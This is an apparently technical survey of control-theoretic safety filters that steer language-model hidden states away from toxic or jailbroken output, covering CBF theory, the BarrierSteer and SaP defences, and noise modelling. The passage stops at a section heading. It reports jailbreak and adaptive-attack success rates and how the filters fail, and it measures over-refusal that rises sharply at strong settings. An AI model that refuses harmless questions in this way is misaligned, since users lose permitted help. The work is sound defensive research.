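A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, updates its token vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and a feedforward network then processes each vector separately. Both operations add a change to the vector instead of replacing it. A computer approximates the solution of a differential equation in the same way, by adding one small change at a time. Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, proves that the token vectors converge to the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers grows, if the updates are Lipschitz.

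*Controllable AI* (2026) treats the layers as discrete steps and notes that the network receives no outside input between the prompt and the last layer. A safety filter therefore needs a place to add a control input. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) provides one by replacing some layers with a differential equation that accepts a control signal. Steering with this signal succeeded in 98 per cent of cases for positive text and 88 per cent for negative text, but the method has no safety condition.

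Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, apply the input to the first token. Their state consists of the token vectors z₁ to z_k, each of which stays on an ellipsoid because every layer rescales the vectors. The input u steers z₁, while the other vectors follow the network's own updates. This resembles a known defence that puts an extra piece of text in front of the prompt, except that here the extra token changes from layer to layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last vector, so they define

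h(z) = c − toxicity(z_k),

where c is a threshold and the toxicity score applies to the text with the predicted token appended.

Since h depends only on z_k and u moves only z₁, the input does not appear in ḣ. But the last token reads z₁ through attention, so moving z₁ changes the velocity of z_k, and u appears in the second derivative. The relative degree is two, as it is for a force that has to control a position. The filter therefore works with

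ψ = ḣ + α(h)

and requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₁(ψ), which is linear in u. If h and ψ both start at or above zero, h stays there through all the layers.

This works only if moving z₁ changes ψ. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, the first token can push the last one's velocity in every direction for almost every choice of attention weights. They express the failures as zeros of a determinant that is an analytic function of the weights. These zeros have measure zero unless the determinant is zero everywhere, and they give an example where it is nonzero. They conclude that, for almost every transformer, any smooth toxicity score is a CBF if its gradient does not vanish on or outside the boundary of the safe set.

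A model that gives the first token enough influence at one state may not do so at another, so that conclusion does not follow. With the other tokens held fixed, some position of z₁ makes h rise fastest, because z₁ moves on a closed surface. Since ḣ is at its maximum there, a small move of z₁ in any direction leaves ḣ unchanged to first order, and L_gψ = 0. The same is true at the position that makes h fall fastest. A state picked at random is unlikely to be like this, but every transformer has such states, and the correction that the filter needs grows without limit near them.

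The paper contains no controller design or experiments, but Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) supply both in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. They recognise that the first token's influence depends on the state, and they limit their guarantee to a region where the designer has checked that influence. But they propose checking it with the same determinant, which can miss the problem. For example, with two tokens on a circle, equal attention to both and an identity matrix for the attention values, the last token turns towards the first at a speed proportional to the sine of the angle between them. This speed is greatest at a right angle, so the first token has no first-order influence on it there, yet the determinant has the same nonzero value at every angle.

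### A filter that keeps its distance

The ordinary CBF condition allows a trajectory to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the classifier or the model could make the text toxic. Singh and colleagues want h to stay above a margin ε and to return to a higher target h_c whenever it drops below that. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit at the margin:

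V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)).

The filter must ensure that

V̇ ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

so that any excess of V over its target value shrinks exponentially. They translate this into a lower limit on ḣ, and then, because the relative degree is two, into a linear constraint on u. With their values of ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it is 0.2, and it may fall at a rate of up to 0.28 when it is 0.4. In continuous time, h then never drops below its starting value or h_c, whichever is lower. The guarantee requires h to start above the margin and to satisfy the limit on ḣ from the beginning, so a prompt that starts at 0.2 must already be improving at a rate of 0.115.

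The filter was tested on a transformer with two tokens that move on a circle. The score is h = cos θ − 0.5, where θ is the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction, so the boundary of the safe set is at 60 degrees. The margin is at 53 degrees and the target at 37. Each filter was run 150 times without disturbances and 40 times at each level of an adversarial disturbance to the input.

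| Result | CBF filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach (lowest h) | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Runs that left the safe set | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that breached the 0.1 margin | – | 1.3% |
| Typical control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Left the safe set, disturbance up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Left the safe set, disturbance up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

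The breaches, in two of the 150 runs, contradict the theorem's prediction for continuous time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time step caused the breaches, but they did not repeat the test with a smaller step. The new filter also used 56 times as much control effort.

The comparison favours the new filter because the CBF filter had no margin. Replacing h with h − 0.3 would give it one. Its condition would become ḣ ≥ −α(h − 0.3), which forces h to rise whenever it is below 0.3 and so gives the same lower limit on h as the new filter. The test therefore shows that a margin helps, but not that a barrier Lyapunov function is the best way to get one.

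Singh and colleagues state that their theory is far from describing a deployed language model. A real model has a fixed number of discrete layers, finite numerical precision and causal masking, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones. Silvestre and colleagues state that their own results also hold with causal masking. The theory assumes that the filter can apply an input of any size and update it continuously. It also requires a toxicity score with continuous second derivatives, which many classifiers lack. A smooth approximation could replace such a classifier if its error never exceeded some η smaller than the margin ε, and the original score would then keep a margin of ε − η. The theory does not model the random choice of tokens, and nobody has yet run the filter on a pretrained model.

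Requiring h to stay positive at every depth may also be stricter than necessary. The next token depends only on the last vector after the final layer, so a filter could let h be negative in the early layers, as some of the diffusion filters do in early sampling steps.

### Tokens as time

Methods that follow one layer from token to token have gone further in practice. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, introduced SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A linear layer followed by a ReLU turns the hidden state z into a list of features g(z), and the safe set consists of the states that satisfy K linear constraints,

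φ_k·g(z) ≤ ξ_k for k = 1, …, K.

Training adjusts the φ_k and ξ_k so that safe states satisfy all the constraints and unsafe states violate at least one. The constraints are linear in the features, so the safe set is a polytope in feature space. The ReLU makes the constraint boundaries piecewise linear in the space of hidden states.

When a token's hidden state falls outside the polytope, SaP uses gradient descent to search for a nearby state that satisfies the constraints. This projection onto the safe set does not model dynamics or limit how fast the state may approach the polytope's boundary.

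The number of walls the polytope needs depends on the features. With SaP's own features, the defence levelled off at 20 to 30 walls for 14 categories of harm together. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each category, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state with a few active features out of many. Two walls were enough for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 per cent on the instruction-tuned version. They measured only classification and did not test the classifiers against attacks.

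### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace SaP's walls with neural barriers and its search with a formula. To train the barriers of their method, BarrierSteer, they attacked each language model in nine ways with 320 harmful requests and had a classifier label each response as safe or unsafe. They gave every token's hidden state at layer 20 the label of the whole response, which produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The states for an opening such as "Sure, here is" are therefore labelled unsafe whenever the response is. This may help the filter react early, but it also means many of the states labelled unsafe belong to innocuous words.

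Four networks each take the hidden state and return one number. For the smallest language model, each network has about six million parameters. Training penalises the networks if any of the four numbers is negative for a safe state, or if none is clearly negative for an unsafe state. The log-sum-exp formula then combines the four numbers into a single barrier h.

Tran and colleagues do not penalize violations of the CBF condition during training because the condition is almost always feasible under the dynamics they assume. These dynamics are ż = u, so the state moves only when the filter moves it, and the filter can move it in any direction. Then L_f h = 0 and L_g h is the gradient of h, so some input satisfies the condition wherever the gradient is nonzero. Almost any smooth classifier is therefore a CBF for this system.

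Let z_t be the hidden state at token t. The unfiltered model moved from z_{t−1} to z_t, so the nominal input is z_t − z_{t−1}, with one token as the unit of time. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − (z_t − z_{t−1})‖² over u, subject to ∇h(z_t)·u ≥ −αh(z_t),

where α is now a positive constant, and replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. With one merged barrier, the one-line formula from the beginning applies. If

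s = ∇h(z_t)·(z_t − z_{t−1}) + αh(z_t),

the new state is

z_t + (max(0, −s) / ‖∇h(z_t)‖²)·∇h(z_t).

The filter runs this calculation only when at least one of the original barriers is negative at z_t. Otherwise it leaves the state alone.

This trigger reverses the usual effect of α. Inside the safe set, a larger α lets h fall faster, so the filter intervenes less. But here the filter acts only after the state has left the safe set, where h is negative and must rise at a rate of at least −αh, so a larger α requires a larger correction.

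Suppose the gradient has length 1 and h has just fallen from −0.5 to −1, as the gradient predicts. With α = 0.01, h must rise by 0.01 over the step instead of falling by 0.5, so the correction adds 0.51 and leaves h at about −0.49. With α = 1, the correction adds 1.5 and brings h to about 0.5. A small α therefore mainly cancels the latest fall, while a large one pushes the state back into the safe set. If h had instead risen from −1.5 to −1, the filter with α = 0.01 would do nothing, even though the state is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

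These figures rely on a linear approximation of h around z_t. Successive hidden states belong to different words and may be far apart. If they are, the gradient at z_t is a poor predictor of how much h changes over the whole step.

The dynamics ż = u also wrongly imply that each state starts from the corrected version of the previous one. In the network, a correction at layer 20 affects only the layers above it. The network computes the next token's state at layer 20 from the text and from lower layers that the filter does not modify, so the correction, however large, can influence that state only by changing which token the model writes. BarrierSteer is therefore closer to correcting each token's state separately than to controlling a trajectory.

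*ODESteer* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents a related method, which uses the logarithm of the ratio between a hidden state's probability among good examples and its probability among bad ones. The method moves the hidden state in the resulting direction in several small steps instead of one. It improved on earlier steering methods by 5.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and by 2.4 per cent on a toxicity test.

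### How well it stops attacks

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests held out from training. The first rows of the table give the average success rate of the nine attack methods used in training. The adaptive attack, which they did not use in training, optimises its prompts against the defended model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless questions in XSTest that the model refuses, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

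| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, no filter | 19.5 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 23.9 |
| Known attacks, SaP | 8.0 | 23.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Known attacks, BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive attack, no filter | 70.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Adaptive attack, SaP | 67.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 63.3 |
| Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer | 53.0 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 24.8 |
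| Over-refusal, no filter | 28.0 | 20.4 | 41.6 | 27.6 |
| Over-refusal, BarrierSteer | 32.0 | 21.0 | 43.4 | 29.4 |
| GSM8K, no filter | 74.22 | 64.22 | 20.92 | 24.94 |
| GSM8K, BarrierSteer | 73.65 | 62.55 | 20.94 | 12.95 |

BarrierSteer stops nearly all the known attacks on all four models, including for requests outside its training data. Part of this success comes from how it calculates each correction. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed correction, the known attacks succeeded in 12.5 or 18.2 per cent of cases, depending on the type of correction.

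The defence against the adaptive attack is much less even. It works very well on Llama, but on Gemma the attack still succeeds more than half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs. The Gemma figure is also the best result from seven values of α. Tran and colleagues write that they used α = 0.01 in the main comparison, but only the Qwen results match their sweep at that value. The results for the other three models match the sweep at α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeds in 73 per cent of cases on Gemma, slightly more often than without a filter, and in 61 per cent on Ministral.

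On Qwen, the filter halves the mathematics score. The score is already 13.0 at α = 0.001, so the strength of the correction does not explain the drop. SaP and two methods that use fixed steering directions cause almost the same drop, which suggests a common cause in how these methods run on Qwen or how the test measured them. General knowledge on MMLU hardly changes at this setting.

The next table shows what happens on Qwen as α increases.

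| α | Known attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Even the smallest α almost stops the known attacks, perhaps because the filter still cancels each decrease in h outside the safe set. Stopping the adaptive attack takes a larger α, and at α = 1 the model refuses three quarters of harmless questions. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increases over-refusal from 21 to 68 per cent and cuts the mathematics score from 62.6 to 10.3. On Gemma, over-refusal stays between 32 and 35 per cent at every setting, but no setting brings the adaptive attack's success rate below 53 per cent. A designer therefore has to choose α separately for each model, and for some models no value may be good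 enough.

### Speed and the shape of the barrier

The formula makes BarrierSteer fast. On Qwen, a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 34 when a solver handles the four barriers as separate constraints. SaP takes 191 milliseconds with its usual 100 search steps and 140 with a single step. These times cover only tokens that trigger a correction. Generating a full set of responses took 35.3 seconds without a filter, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP.

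Tran and colleagues tested whether the barriers need to be neural networks by training one neural barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, then repeating the experiment with linear probes, each of which is a single flat boundary in the space of hidden states. Without a filter, Qwen gave harmful responses to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts. This fell to 0.86 per cent with the merged neural barriers and 2.89 per cent with the merged linear probes. The gap was wider when the barriers were kept as separate constraints, with rates of 1.8 per cent for the neural barriers and 8.9 per cent for the linear probes.

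The separate constraints give the cleaner comparison because this experiment merges the barriers in an unusual way. Tran and colleagues set the sharpness of the log-sum-exp formula to 0.01, whereas the main experiments use 100. With 14 barriers, the merged value is then at least 264 below their average. Unless the barriers take very large values, the merged barrier is negative everywhere, and any state that triggers the filter receives a very strong push. At a sharpness of 5 or more, the merged barrier stayed close to the lowest of the 14, and the harmful rate was between 7.6 and 9.0 per cent, worse than the single-barrier average of 4.7 per cent. The experiment did not measure over-refusal or usefulness, so the strong push's effect on them is unknown.

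### The missing randomness

A language model normally draws each token at random, but neither kind of filter models this randomness. When the filter treats layers as time steps, the omission is harmless within a single pass, because the layers' computation is deterministic once the text is fixed. The randomness enters afterwards, when the model draws a token using the probabilities that the last vector gives to the whole vocabulary. Silvestre and colleagues score only the text with the predicted token appended. If that score considers only the most likely token, the model may still draw a toxic one. The score would also jump whenever a different token became the most likely, but the theory needs a smooth score.

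The model then adds the sampled token to the text and begins a new pass from a new initial state. The theorem covers one token at a time, and its guarantee holds only if h and ψ start the pass at or above zero. The newly sampled token can violate this condition even if the previous pass was safe.

When each time step is a token, random sampling makes the dynamics random, because the next hidden state depends on which token the model wrote. Tran and colleagues describe generation as a stochastic process, but their equation for the dynamics, ż = u, has no noise term, and their quadratic program has no margin for variance and no limit on the probability of failure. In their tests the models always chose the most likely token, so the results do not show how the filter performs when tokens are sampled randomly. Suppose a corrected state still leaves a 2 per cent chance of a harmful continuation.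 A model that always chooses the most likely token would never write it, but a user who requested 100 random responses would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The abstract of an earlier version of *BarrierSteer* mentions "rigorous theoretical guarantees". The version for the machine-learning conference ICML makes its guarantees conditional on the barriers capturing the intended safety property, and Tran and colleagues state that they give no worst-case guarantee. Even a perfect barrier would not give the kind of bound derived in the earlier sections for random systems, such as a maximum probability that the hidden state leaves the safe set within 500 tokens.

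A filter could apply the average or per-step condition to the next hidden state. It would have to run each likely next token through the first 20 layers, evaluate h on each result and weight the results by the tokens' probabilities. This is the same procedure as testing candidate tokens with a text classifier, but with 20 layers of the language model in place of a small network. An alternative that takes less computation is to model the effect of random token sampling as noise in the hidden state and estimate the size of that noise from recorded text.

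## Noise and control in thousands of dimensions

A finite-horizon bound for a hidden state requires a model of the state's noise. Researchers have fitted SDEs to hidden states, but much of the noise in these fits reflects differences between texts rather than the randomness the bounds assume. High dimension is a separate problem, because a little noise in each of 4,096 coordinates can add up to an Itô correction larger than the barrier's highest value.

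### Where the randomness enters

A language model's computation is normally random only when it samples a token, so σ is zero from layer to layer. *Heads or Tails* (2025) represents the sampling step as a function that takes the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token.

The hidden state changes randomly from one token to the next, and *BarrierSteer* leaves this randomness out of its model ż = u. The next state can take only as many values as there are tokens, so the noise is not Brownian. Suppose h = 0.5, and one token with a probability of 0.1 per cent would take h to −1 while all the others leave it unchanged. The chance of leaving the safe set is then 0.1 per cent, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put it below one in 10²⁵.

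Some newer models sample their hidden states at random. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) trains a model to reason in a sequence of sampled vectors before it writes an answer, and *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) generates hidden states by denoising. The SDE theory fits these models better than it fits most language models, which do not sample their hidden states.

### SDEs fitted to hidden states

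In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand chunks of 50 tokens. They passed each chunk through GPT-2 medium and recorded the last token's hidden state after each of the 24 layers. These states form a cloud that rotates and stretches from layer to layer. They predict a token's state by applying the cloud's rotation and stretch to that token's state at an earlier layer. They model the error as independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate, with variance 0.64·e^(0.18t) at layer t, and extend the result to an SDE with linear drift.

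A linear classifier trained to separate predicted states from true ones was right in only 46 to 61 per cent of cases. The two distributions therefore overlap, but individual predictions may still be far from their own targets. The error variance depends only on the layer being predicted, so it is the same whether layer 20 is predicted from layer 19 or from layer 10. Noise that accumulates step by step would not produce this pattern. A filter needs the variance over short ranges, but over a single layer the SDE produces only about a sixth of the variance that Sarfati and colleagues measured.

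Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, track the final-layer state from the end of one sentence to the end of the next, using about 40,000 such transitions from eight language models. A single linear map predicted the next state with an R² of 0.51, and its errors formed clusters. They therefore fitted four regimes, each with its own linear drift and noise, and let the process switch between them at random. This raised R² to 0.68 on held-out trajectories, although their comparison with simpler versions lists 0.74 for the full model. The fitted model does not transfer well between language models. When fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems, it reached an R² of 0.73 on that model but 0.48 on Mistral-7B for the same problems.

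Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, also treats layers as time steps, using the small Pythia models. For each token in the vocabulary, Quemy averages the hidden states at every position just before that token and follows the average from layer to layer.

| Fitted model | Time step | Dimensions kept | What they retain | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | One layer | 256 of 1,024 | Next-token probabilities, with about 10% of the divergence between unrelated texts | Predicted and true clouds hard to separate |
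| Carson and Reisizadeh | One sentence | 40 of 2,048 or more | About 50% of the variance | R² = 0.68 |
| Quemy | One layer | 16 of 768 | 82.7% of the variance | Median R² = 0.83 |

The 256 dimensions in the first row come from a separate truncation test, and the SDE uses all 1,024. Quemy's figure of 82.7 per cent is for all layers pooled together. The same 16 dimensions hold only 12 per cent of the variance at the input and 52 per cent at the output. Quemy also finds that the noise is correlated between coordinates and changes with the state, whereas Sarfati and colleagues find the same independent noise in every direction.

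### Whose probability is it?

Sarfati and colleagues emphasise that each prompt's path is "completely deterministic". Their noise term covers everything about the next state that cannot be predicted from the last token's current position, such as the effect of the rest of the prompt. An exit probability computed from this SDE therefore describes a population of prompts.

Suppose that 2 per cent of prompts always lead to an unsafe state at layer 20 and the others never do. An SDE fitted to all the prompts might give an exit probability of 2 per cent, which would be correct for a prompt drawn at random. But each of the bad prompts would fail every time it was run.

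Quemy's simulations give direct evidence of the problem. When each simulated token received fresh noise at every layer, the simulated cloud was only about half as wide as the real one in the middle of the network. When each simulated token instead received the sequence of errors recorded for one real token, the width was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real value at every layer except the last. The errors therefore persist along a token's path, whereas the noise in an SDE is independent from step to step. Quemy describes the fitted noise as what the drift leaves unexplained, "not a diffusion we have established".

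Noise estimated from a fit across sentences combines sampling randomness with differences between texts that have similar projected states. To separate the two, a designer can have the model continue the same text many times with different random numbers and measure the spread of the resulting states. This spread is the sampling noise for that text, and repeating the measurement on many texts shows how much the noise varies between them.

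### How noise adds up across coordinates

Suppose a designer has measured the noise and wants to keep the hidden state z inside a ball of radius r, so

h = r² − |z|².

If each of d coordinates has independent noise of strength σ, the matrix of second derivatives is −2 times the identity, and the Itô correction is

½ × σ² × (−2d) = −σ²d.

In the earlier disc example, with two dimensions and σ = 0.2, the correction was −0.08. With d = 4,096, σ = 0.02 and r = 1, it is about −1.64. This is about 20 times larger, even though the noise in each coordinate is ten times weaker. Over one unit of time, noise typically moves the state by σ√d = 1.28, which is more than the radius of the ball.

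At the centre, as in the disc, the input has no immediate effect on h. If α(h) = αh with α constant, the zeroing condition there is −1.64 ≥ −α, which no input can satisfy unless α is at least 1.64. A larger α makes the finite-horizon bound decay faster, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe from the centre is at most e^(−1.64T), or 19 per cent for one unit of time and 0.03 per cent for five.

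In discrete time the average condition fails completely. If the noise acts once per step with the same strength, the expected next value of h is

1 − |planned position|² − 1.64,

which is at most −0.64 whatever the input. No constant a between 0 and 1 can satisfy the condition from any state in the ball. The filter could instead correct each state after the model has drawn the token, as the diffusion filters do with their noise. It would then need no Itô correction, but even a state that started at the centre would typically need to be pulled back by 0.28 at every step.

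In high dimensions this noise acts on the distance from the centre almost like a steady outward push, the same effect that gives the Bessel process its outward drift. Without a filter, a state that starts at the centre leaves the ball after about 0.61 units of time, give or take a few per cent. The randomness of h, however, does not grow with the dimension d. At the boundary σ_h² is always 4σ² = 0.0016, so the extra term in the probability-one condition, σ_h²/h, does not grow with d either.

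The width of the network matters less than the total variance of the noise. If the noise acted in only 40 of the 4,096 directions, with σ = 0.02 in each, the correction would be −0.016. In the fit by Sarfati and colleagues, noise acts in all 1,024 directions, with a variance of about 1 per coordinate per layer at layer 12. The correction is then about −1,000 per layer for a ball of any radius.

### Choosing a different barrier

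Part of the problem comes from the choice of h. For any barrier that depends only on the distance ρ = |z|, the Itô correction is

½σ²[h″(ρ) + (d − 1)h′(ρ)/ρ].

Only the second term depends on the dimension. This term and the effect of an inward push are both proportional to the slope h′, so an inward speed of (d − 1)σ²/(2ρ) cancels the term. In the example this speed is 0.82 at the boundary and 1.64 halfway to the centre, but it becomes infinite at the centre. A barrier that is constant near the centre avoids this because its slope and curvature are zero there.

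Suppose h equals 1 up to ρ = 0.5 and then falls smoothly to 0 at ρ = 1 along a fifth-degree polynomial. With the dimension-dependent term cancelled, h falls by at most 0.005 per unit of time on average. A state that starts in the flat region then has a below 5 per cent chance of leaving the ball within ten units of time, while the quadratic barrier guarantees practically nothing over the same period. This assumes that the filter acts continuously and can offset the network's own drift. One correction per token is too few when the noise moves the state by more than the ball's radius between corrections.

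A linear barrier, h = c − w·z, has zero second derivatives, so it has no Itô correction. If w has length 1, the noise in h is σ = 0.02 in any dimension, and the problem is the same as for a point on a line. By the reflection principle, a state with no drift that starts 0.1 from the boundary has about an 11 per cent chance of crossing it within ten units of time.

The log-sum-exp formula can merge several linear barriers with only a small correction. If every w has length 1, the correction is never below −½λσ², which is −0.02 for a sharpness of λ = 100. However, flat boundaries may separate safe from unsafe states poorly, as the linear probes did in the BarrierSteer experiments.

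The designer can also project the hidden state onto k chosen directions and use a curved barrier on the projection. The ball's correction then shrinks from −σ²d to −σ²k, or from −1.64 to −0.016 for k = 40. The barrier does not restrict the other 4,056 directions, so the designer has to know that they do not matter for safety.

The discarded coordinates also affect how the projected state moves. Carson and Reisizadeh call this leakage and define it as the largest relative change in the drift when the state shifts slightly in a discarded direction. They assume it is much smaller than 1, but their upper bound on it includes the share of the drift outside the 40 dimensions, which they put at 0.50. (If half the variance is missing, the figure should be √0.5, or about 0.71.) Their bound therefore does not support the assumption. If the discarded coordinates can change the projected drift by up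 to e, the filter needs a margin of ‖∇h‖e, as it does for a learned model with an error of e.

Keeping more dimensions does not necessarily improve the fit. When Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their four regimes without the projection, R² fell to 0.60, which they attribute to overfitting or excess noise. A projection can also distort the dynamics. Quemy built an artificial flow that was linear in all 768 dimensions, but when projected to 16 dimensions it looked almost as curved as the real flow.

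### Estimating the curvature

With a neural barrier, the matrix of second derivatives has no simple formula. For d = 4,096 it has about 17 million entries, and the filter would need a new matrix at every state. Lin and Egerstedt point out that leaving out the correction amounts to treating h as linear. For the ball, that would ignore an average fall of 1.64 per unit of time in a function whose highest value is 1.

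Hutchinson's estimator gives the trace without the full matrix. Write A = σᵀ∇²hσ, and draw a vector v whose entries are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

vᵀAv = (sum of the diagonal entries) + (sum of A_ij·v_i·v_j over i ≠ j).

Each product v_i·v_j with i ≠ j averages to zero, so vᵀAv averages to the trace of A. A computer can find the product of ∇²h and a vector by differentiating the gradient of h along that vector, which takes a few times as long as computing the gradient. Skorski (2020) explains in *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* that a single draw gives a noisy estimate, so users average many draws.

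The number of draws the filter needs depends on the shape of h. For the ball, A is diagonal and one draw gives the exact answer. With Gaussian entries in v instead, a single estimate of the correction has a standard deviation of 0.036, or about 2 per cent of 1.64. If h curves upwards in half the directions and downwards equally strongly in the other half, the true correction is zero, but the standard deviation is still 0.036. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1,300 draws.

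*Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations* (2025) reports this cancellation in a predator-prey model. The paper uses the largest eigenvalues instead and names two improved estimators, Hutch++ and XTrace, as alternatives.

*FESSNC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses Hutchinson's estimator to train neural controllers for random systems faster. Random errors in the estimates do little harm in training because they average out over many steps. In a running filter, an estimate that is too high loosens the safety constraint at that moment. The designer can subtract a few standard errors from the estimate, but the condition still holds only with high probability at each step, and the failure probabilities add up over the horizon.

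### Estimating the noise

The trace formula still requires σ. For d = 4,096, the covariance matrix σσᵀ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if the noise depends on the state, the matrix differs from state to state. Quemy estimated the drift and covariance at each state from its 64 nearest neighbours. In 8 dimensions, this predicted the next step better than a linear map at all 12 layer transitions, but in 64 dimensions at only one, because the nearest neighbours were too far away.

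In 4,096 dimensions, 64 neighbours can show variation in at most 63 directions, so the estimated noise would be zero in at least 4,033 others. A filter that used this estimate would treat movement in those directions as free of risk. More complex formulas for the drift also need far more data. For example, a quadratic map has 2,145 coefficients per output coordinate in 64 dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096.

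Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Learning of Safety-Critical Control with Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the average rate of change of h from recorded changes in h, instead of estimating the covariance. That average is all the filter needs at each state. They assume f and g are known, record the system without control inputs, and train a network to generalise from the recorded states to the rest of the safe set.

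For the ball, 100 runs from the same state on the boundary would estimate the average fall of 1.64 to within about 0.005. In a language model, the designer could draw 100 next tokens for the same text and compute h for each resulting hidden state. This would measure sampling noise without mixing in differences between prompts.

To allow for the network's errors, Wang and colleagues require the estimated drift of h to exceed a positive margin throughout the safe set. This tightens their earlier condition, m_h ≥ 0, and gives the same bound, h(x)/M. It also fails on bounded sets for the same reason, because the true drift of h cannot be positive where h is highest. A designer could instead require

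(estimated drift of h) − e ≥ −kh,

where e bounds the estimation error, and accept the finite-horizon bound with decay rate k. The bound e has to hold throughout the safe set, and samples cannot cover a set in thousands of dimensions.

### Corrections that leave familiar territory

A filter on hidden states writes the new state directly, and that state may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. A robot's filter changes a motor command instead, so the robot still moves to a physically possible state.

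Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces. The main reason is that prompts form a countable set, so they produce only countably many states, and the steered state would have to match one of them exactly. The theorem does not show that the steered state is harmful or even unusual, since a tiny rounding error would also move a state off these points. The important quantity for a filter is the distance from the corrected state to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

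*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that natural hidden states lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, and that later layers process a state less reliably the further it is from that surface. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, report that stronger steering makes the text less fluent and that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the hidden state to work. Corrections of that size are far beyond the range in which a barrier's gradient reliably predicts the change in h.

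One remedy is to move along the surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this with moving in a straight line, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Paths along the fitted surface moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while straight lines produced output patterns far from the natural ones.

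A CBF filter could do something similar by using only the part of ∇h that lies along the surface. If the gradient has length 1 and that part has length 0.1, the correction has to be ten times as long to raise h by the same amount. A ratio of this size is plausible, because the training data do little to determine the gradient in directions where natural states hardly vary, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a component of about √(40/4,096) ≈ 0.1 in any given 40-dimensional subspace. If the surface is curved, a straight step of that length may leave it again.

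Luo and colleagues instead repair the state after steering. They trained a diffusion model on one billion hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. To repair a steered state, they mix it equally with Gaussian noise and denoise the result in about 20 steps. This made the steered model's text more fluent at the same strength of steering.

The denoiser has 3.4 billion parameters, so 20 steps take roughly eight times the computation the language model needs for one token. It also models each token's state separately, so a repaired state may be natural in general but wrong for the text at hand. Denoising can also undo the correction, which is the larger difficulty for a safety filter. The filter would have to evaluate h again after the repair, and the noise added during the repair makes the forward pass random.

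## What a learned representation hides from the filter

A filter on a latent state can guarantee the real system's safety only if the latent state determines whether that system is safe. A learned encoder may discard information that safety depends on. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in robots with a world model, a network that encodes camera images and other sensor readings as a latent state z and predicts how z changes when the robot acts.

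Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter of this kind for failures that are easy to recognise and hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. The method then computes

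V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over u of the expected V at the next latent state).

If the world model is deterministic, V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. When V gets too low, the filter switches from the robot's own policy to one trained to keep V high. In a simulated task with cluttered objects, the filter reduced failures by 63.6 per cent. But the paper notes that even an exact solution would ensure only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

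### States that share a latent state

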